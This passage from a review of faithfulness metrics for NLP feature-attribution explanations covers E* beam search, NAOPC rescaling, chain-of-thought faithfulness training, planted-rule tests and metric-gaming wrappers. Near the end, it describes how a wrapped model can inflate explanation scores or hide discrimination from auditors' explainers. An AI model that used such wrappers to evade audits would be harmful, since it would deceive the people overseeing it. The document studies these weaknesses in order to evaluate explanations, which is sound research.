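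E*'s scores fell slightly faster than the others' on comprehensiveness and on the share of words deleted before a flip, and at a similar rate on the remaining metrics. E* still led at $s=4$. Zhou and Shah conclude that there is "at most a slight model overfitting phenomenon", and they note that a score that starts higher has further to fall. Their reading is reasonable, but they did not include, for comparison, an explanation known to exploit the model, so it is unclear how steeply such an explanation's scores would have fallen.

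Zhou and Shah ran a second check that involves no deletions. They measured how well each explainer's attributions for the positive class matched SST's human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. E* had the second-highest average correlation, after LIME, though no explainer matched the ratings closely. The check assumes that an accurate sentiment classifier relies mainly on words with strong sentiment. If so, a search that promoted irrelevant words would have scored poorly. But the ratings record what people find positive or negative, so a faithful explanation could also score poorly if the model uses words in unexpected ways.

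Both checks could miss a subtler failure. The model might respond strongly and consistently to a word when other words are missing, yet make little use of it in complete sentences. This would not show up as noise in the ranking, because the word would have the same effect in most fragments. If the word carried sentiment, the human ratings would not reveal the problem either.

### Using the search as a measuring tool

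Edin and colleagues used the same kind of search for a different purpose, to judge how good a given comprehensiveness score is. That depends on the best and worst scores the model allows. They call the underlying quantity the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output as words are removed in a given order.

Two simple models show why the limits matter. Each computes a weighted sum of four features, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The weights are a perfect explanation of each model, yet their comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher because the model relies mostly on one feature, not because the explanation is better.

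Edin and colleagues therefore run beam search twice for each model and input, once for the highest attainable AOPC and once for the lowest, and rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

One equation in their paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but their algorithm uses the formula above. With that formula, the best possible comprehensiveness score is 1 and the worst is 0. The perfect explanations of the two simple models both score 1.

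Real models differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, where an exhaustive search was feasible, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

They then applied the rescaling to longer texts from five datasets, using twelve models and eight explainers. Kendall's rank correlation measures how far the rankings before and after rescaling agree, with 1 for an identical order:

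| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 38 percent of pairs switched order, and 0.97 means that fewer than 2 percent did. The rankings of models usually changed more than those of explainers. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, because the ranking of models did not change there, although Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets.

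Explainer rankings are stable partly because rescaling cannot change which explanation scores better for a given model and input. It can change the order only when scores are averaged across inputs, because inputs with a narrow range of possible scores gain weight. Zhou and Shah compared explainers on a single model, so this problem poses little threat to their results. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared raw scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues, and warn that these studies' conclusions may be misleading. The limits on possible scores also matter for Tropeano and colleagues' comparison of language models before and after removing attention layers.

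Rescaled scores show how much room is left for improvement. On Yelp, the best explainer reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the explainers' simplifying assumptions, such as independence between features, fit the RoBERTa model badly. They also acknowledge that metrics of this kind may measure similarity between methods rather than true faithfulness, an objection they credit partly to Zhou and Shah. Rescaling does not resolve this objection, because a faithful explanation will appear to fall short if the search reaches the upper limit by exploiting the model's odd reactions to incomplete sentences.

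A beam size of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets. At that size, a search with BERT on an A100 graphics card took about a minute for an input of a hundred words and about ten minutes for the longest inputs. The news dataset AG-News needed a beam size of 1,000, although its texts have a median of only 37 words. Each search then takes roughly 1.4 million runs of the model, compared with fewer than 7,000 at a beam size of 5. Edin and colleagues suggest that the models for this dataset may rely on combinations of words whose effect appears only when several are removed together. Zhou and Shah's success with a single beam may therefore not carry over to other data.

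### Training language models on faithfulness metrics

Goodhart's law predicts that optimising one metric will fail to improve others meant to measure the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this systematically on a different kind of explanation, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Their method, FaithMATE, optimises one metric at a time and measures the effect on the others.

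Sun and colleagues used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). For every question, they had a model write 40 versions of its reasoning and used one metric to pick the most and least faithful versions. They then trained the model either to imitate the best version or to prefer it to the worst.

Four of the metrics, which they call contextual, alter the written reasoning and record how the probability of the original answer changes:

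- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Adding mistake** inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- **Filler token** replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.

The probability should fall if the reasoning matters, except under paraphrasing, where it should stay the same.

Training usually improved the metric it targeted, in 29 of 30 cases with preference training and 26 of 30 with imitation. The other contextual metrics improved much less reliably, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, compared with about half expected if the metrics were unrelated. Some metrics conflicted. Training on the adding mistake metric worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because a model that learns to react to every change in its reasoning also reacts to harmless rewording.

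Combining objectives did not remove the conflict. Sun and colleagues merged pairs of trained Llama models, each trained on a different metric. Merging the early-answering and filler-token models raised the early-answering score to 0.376, from 0.121 in the original model. But all six merged models did worse on paraphrasing than the original, including the three with a component trained on paraphrasing.

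Sun and colleagues also included a metric that intervenes on the model's parameters instead of its text. It makes the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step at a time and counts how often the answer changes. Training on a contextual metric improved this parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83 percent). Training on the parametric score improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more reliable target. The LogiQA count leaves out a Llama model trained by imitation, for which four of the five contextual scores fell. Including that model brings the LogiQA count to 24 of 30, so the rate on both datasets is 80 percent, slightly below the rate for training on contextual metrics.

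Gains under both kinds of intervention are better evidence of greater faithfulness than gains under several ways of editing text, but they do not prove it. Accuracy rose in every configuration on OpenBookQA, so some scores may have improved together because the models had become better at the task. Unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content can also change the parametric metric's score substantially, according to a finding cited in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun and colleagues claim only to measure how far the metrics agree under optimisation, not to validate any of them.

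These results do not transfer directly to E*. Zhou and Shah leave the model unchanged and optimise only its explanation, while FaithMATE changes the model that writes the reasoning. A higher score after training could mean that the model has begun to rely more on what it writes. FaithMATE's experiments show that the result of a Goodhart test can depend heavily on the dataset and model. Training on adding mistake improved other contextual metrics in 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA, the worst result of the four datasets, and in 14 of 18 on LogiQA, the best. On OpenBookQA, gains spread to other metrics in 18 of 24 cases for the Llama model but only 13 of 24 for Gemma, the smallest of the three. Zhou and Shah used one classifier and one dataset, so they could not have observed this variation.

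## Experiments that alter the data or the model

The scores discussed so far measure how a trained model responds to altered inputs. Tests with a planted rule are a more independent standard, because researchers know in advance which words an explanation should highlight.

### Planting a rule

Zhou and Shah took this method from an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, they imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that puts a timestamp on its images. Because the centre's images show cancer more often, the detector could learn to rely on the timestamp. But it could also ignore the timestamp and use medical signs, so even a perfect link between timestamp and cancer would not prove that the detector uses the timestamp.

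They solve this by weakening every other clue. They keep each label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add a mark that matches the new label. A model that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ the original content doesn't help predict the new label, so a model that does much better than 50 percent on a large test set must be using the mark.

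Zhou and Shah applied this to film reviews. They replaced every label with a coin toss and then changed the text to match, in one of three ways:

- **Short insertion** adds one word at the beginning or end, such as "excellent" for a positive label or "terrible" for a negative one.
- **Long insertion** adds a sentence, such as "I like this movie." or "A total waste of time."
- **Replacement** swaps common words throughout the text. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all become "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. This changed 27 percent of the words on average.

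The two-sided version of each rule alters reviews of both classes, and the one-sided version alters only positive reviews.

Zhou and Shah scored the explanations with two measures from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). If a text contains five planted words, precision is the share of them that the explanation ranks in its top five. Normalised rank is the position of the lowest-ranked planted word divided by the length of the text, so lower is better. An explanation of a 25-word text that ranks four planted words in the top five and the fifth in 15th place has a precision of 0.8 and a normalised rank of 0.6.

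The table shows precision, with an average over the six tests:

| Explainer | Short, two-sided | Short, one-sided | Long, two-sided | Long, one-sided | Replacement, two-sided | Replacement, one-sided | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
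| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Random numbers | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

E*, LIME and occlusion all found every short insertion. E* clearly led only on one-sided long insertions, where LIME and the gradient method still had better normalised ranks (0.32 and 0.30, against 0.38 for E*). When E* missed a planted word, it tended to rank that word far down.

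On average, E* and LIME tie. This is evidence against the Goodhart worry, because optimising the comp-suff difference did not make E* worse than the best heuristic explainer at finding a known rule. But it did not make E* better either, even though E* clearly outscored LIME on the comp-suff difference for the ordinary classifier. The gradient method has the best average normalised rank, 0.38 compared with 0.40 for LIME and 0.42 for E*, although it had the lowest comp-suff difference of the five heuristic explainers.

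### Why E* misses some planted words

Zhou and Shah explain the uneven results by how well each rule fits the scores that E* optimises. Under the one-sided rule, deleting the inserted sentence from a positive review leaves an ordinary review, which the model learned to classify as negative. The prediction flips, so the search finds the sentence. Under the two-sided rule, deletion leaves a review with no inserted sentence. The training data contained no such reviews, so the model could predict either label.

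This cannot be the whole explanation, because two-sided short insertions have the same problem and E* still found all of them. Another likely cause is that the model can predict the label without every planted word. "Waste" alone is usually enough to recognise "A total waste of time", and under the two-sided replacement rule a single "the" can reveal the label. Randomising the labels guarantees that an accurate model uses some of the planted words, but precision counts all of them as correct, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could score below 1.

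A model can also base a prediction on something that is missing. It might learn to look only for the positive sentences and call every other review negative, ignoring the negative sentences. Zhou and colleagues handle this in images by accepting attributions to any place where a mark for either class could appear. Text has no such fixed places, and an absent word can't be given an attribution score. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this limit of feature attributions and leave the unaltered negative reviews out of the one-sided results.

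### What the explainer cannot know

Only the evaluator knows which words the rule added, so an explainer cannot search for a perfect score in advance. Planted rules are therefore a more independent check on E* than the four extra metrics that Zhou and Shah computed from the model's outputs.

Researchers could still tune a method to rules they have already seen. Bastings and colleagues found that small choices, such as whether a gradient method starts from the model's raw scores or its probabilities, can change a method's results considerably. A new rule is therefore a better test than one the method's developers have used before.

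The main limit is that researchers can plant only some kinds of rule. Zhou and Shah's rules are simple, and because the labels are random, nothing in the text except the planted words helps predict them. Bastings and colleagues kept the original reviews and labels and added 20 percent more examples that follow a planted rule, so their models still had to judge real reviews. Some of their rules need two special words together, or two words in a particular order. To confirm that a model had learned the rule, they tested it on examples that all followed the rule. Accuracy was at least 99.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for models trained only on the original data.

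They planted only rules about words, because people could hardly recognise a grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. An explainer that passes may still fail elsewhere. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so results from a model trained on planted data may not apply to the model someone wants to explain.

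### Inputs unlike the training data

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how the model responds to texts with many words missing, and such texts are often out-of-distribution inputs. The two-sided insertions are one case of this wider problem.

Hase and colleagues accept that such a response is a fact about the model. If its confidence falls when words are removed, the removal caused the fall. They object that the response may partly reflect chance, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The model never saw this symbol during training, so its response depends heavily on factors such as the random numbers training started from.

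To reduce the problem, Hase and colleagues trained models on partial inputs as well. They added a second copy of every training example, with 50 to 95 percent of the words hidden and the label unchanged. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average. They then looked for the explanations with the best scores on ordinary and retrained BERT models. The table gives the best score that any of their methods found, multiplied by 100:

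| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, retrained model | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0 | 86.2 | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 72.8 | 47.8 | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.3 | 38.7 | −20.8 | −20.3 |
| SST-2 | 56.3 | 49.3 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| MultiRC | 40.0 | 28.6 | −10.2 | −9.8 |
| FEVER | 37.7 | 24.1 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

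The best comprehensiveness fell by 25 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but by less than 2 on SNLI. Sufficiency became much worse on SNLI but changed by less than 4 points elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues infer that the scores are easier to optimise when partial inputs are out-of-distribution, because a search can then more easily find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. That is plausible, but the retraining also rewards a model for giving the original label when most of the words are missing. A model that can do this will have lower comprehensiveness even if its score before retraining was sound.

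LIME's scores help to separate the two effects. If search beat LIME only by exploiting odd responses to fragments, its lead should vanish after retraining. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness lead of Hase and colleagues' best search method shrank from 20.8 points to 11.6, and on MultiRC the method went from 0.2 points ahead of LIME to 1.6 behind. On SNLI, however, its lead grew from 5.8 to 10.8. On SST-2, a version of Zhou and Shah's film-review data, the lead was 3.9 points before retraining and 3.5 after. The SST-2 sentences tested were short enough to try every possible explanation, so a weak search method cannot have affected that result.

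This is fairly reassuring for E*, but Zhou and Shah used a different model, longer sentences and a cruder way of removing words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing randomly chosen words. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's access to them. Zhou and Shah deleted words, used an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, and considered the choice of removal method beyond the scope of their paper. It is therefore still unclear how much of E*'s high score comes from unfamiliar inputs.

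Hase and colleagues recommend optimisation for models trained on partial inputs. They also defend it against an objection about a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a few digits that preserve the model's answer could return a single 8, even though the model counted all the digits. They reply that the search worked but the objective was wrong, and that finding out which digits the model used requires a score that measures use.

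### Beam search on models trained for masking

Madsen and colleagues tried Zhou and Shah's beam search on RoBERTa models trained to handle missing words. In each training batch, half the examples had a random share of their words masked, from none to all. This did not reduce performance on complete texts in any of 16 datasets. They also ran a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations on new inputs with those on familiar ones. After this training, masked inputs passed the test in almost all cases, although such a test cannot prove that an input is in-distribution.

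The beam search looked for the masking order with the highest comprehensiveness. To score an explanation, Madsen and colleagues masked the top-ranked words in steps of 10 percent and measured how much further the model's performance fell than under random masking. On SST-2, beam search scored 56.4, occlusion 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8. With the smaller of two RoBERTa models, beam search came first on 9 of the 12 datasets where they ran it. Occlusion came first on BoolQ (26.3 to 21.2), CoLA (52.0 to 50.6) and, by 0.2 points, a simple question-answering task. They did not run beam search on four datasets with long texts because it would have taken too much computation.

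Madsen and colleagues attribute occlusion's wins to beam search only approximating the best order. They recomputed occlusion after every masking step, which probably helped too, because it lets occlusion adjust to the words already masked and makes it a kind of search itself. They did not test LIME or SHAP, the strongest heuristic explainers in Zhou and Shah's comparison.

The experiment shows that beam search can do well without out-of-distribution inputs. It provides less evidence about Goodhart's law, because the final score closely resembles the one the search optimised. The approach also requires developers to plan for explanations before they train the model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an alternative both to explaining finished models and to using only architectures simple enough to understand.

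### Changing the model to raise the score

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed the model while keeping the explanations the same, and reached a much more negative conclusion about comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Their method puts a wrapper around an existing classifier. For each explainer they treat the top 10 percent of words as the explanation, and they train a second network to tell complete texts from partial ones. The wrapper then works as follows:

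1. If the text is complete, the original classifier handles it, so the prediction and the explanation stay the same.
2. If the text contains only the explanation, the wrapper gives the predicted class a confidence of 1.
3. If the explanation is missing from the text, the wrapper gives that class a confidence of 0.

If the original confidence is $c$, comprehensiveness can be at most $c$ and sufficiency at best $c-1$. The comp-suff difference therefore cannot exceed 1. On Movies, a set of film reviews, the wrapper came close to that limit. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, and the table restores the usual direction, in which lower is better.)

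| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after | Comp-suff difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Attention explanations use the weights that control how strongly the model draws on each word. Their comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the highlighted words had not changed. Random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. The paper gives identical figures for random words on Movies and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error, but 0.65 is higher than unmodified LIME's score on both datasets.

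These high scores are accurate in one sense, because the wrapped model does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are removed. They are misleading only if an explanation is supposed to describe how the model handles complete texts, which is what most people want to know. The wrapper is designed to make a model behave differently on fragments than on ordinary inputs, an effect that the mask symbol in Hase and colleagues' example has unintentionally.

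Zhou and Shah, by contrast, kept the model fixed and searched for a better explanation. On a leaderboard where every entrant must explain the same fixed model, nobody can use the wrapper, but an entrant can take first place with a beam search and no new idea about what importance means. If entrants may supply their own models, a high score need not reflect the explanation at all, since even random words can earn one. Hsia and colleagues' experiment is therefore a strong argument against comparing scores between models that entrants control, but it does not show that E* is a bad explanation of an unmodified model.

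A second experiment by Hsia and colleagues addresses that question more directly, because it optimises the explanation. It targets EVAL-X, an evaluation method that trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether this model can recover the correct label from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7 percent accuracy, and with a hundred it reached 92.4, almost the classifier's own 92.5. Yet the highlighted words contained no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction. Training the evaluator on masked texts is therefore not enough to make a score safe to optimise. Comprehensiveness is harder to inflate in this way, because it measures how the explained model responds rather than how a separate evaluator does.

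Developers can also use wrappers to deceive auditors. Zhou and Shah cite earlier work in which modifying a model hid its discrimination from heuristic explainers, and they warn that E* may have the same weakness. The search for E* runs the model on thousands of partial texts, so a dishonest developer could write a wrapper that gives special responses to them.

### Demonstrable utility

Instead of such scores, Zhou and Shah propose "demonstrable utility", the measurable benefit of an explanation in a practical task. People who have the explanation should do better than people who have none or an older kind. Optimizing explanations against a formula cannot guarantee success, because the result depends on what people do with them.

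Zhou and Shah cite three papers that cast doubt on whether explanations help people find spurious correlations, check fairness or make decisions. In one of these, they and their co-authors Booth and Ribeiro trained 100 image classifiers to distinguish similar bird species. The labels were random, so the only useful clue was a planted change to the image, such as a watermark or blurring. For the 70 percent of models with an accuracy above 95 percent, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the area where the change could appear. SHAP did best of five methods, but it put only 69 percent there on average, and the area covered 40 percent of the image. A developer who relied on these attributions could easily overlook the planted change.

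That experiment tested explanations without users. To test E* directly, researchers could give developers a model with a planted flaw, show some of them E*, others LIME and others no explanation, and count how many in each group find the flaw. Zhou and Shah did not run such a test, so their recommendation of E* is based on its scores and the planted rules.

A benefit in one task may also not carry over to another. Bastings and colleagues note that highlights that merely look plausible can help people annotate text. The same highlights could mislead a developer who needs to know why the model made a mistake.
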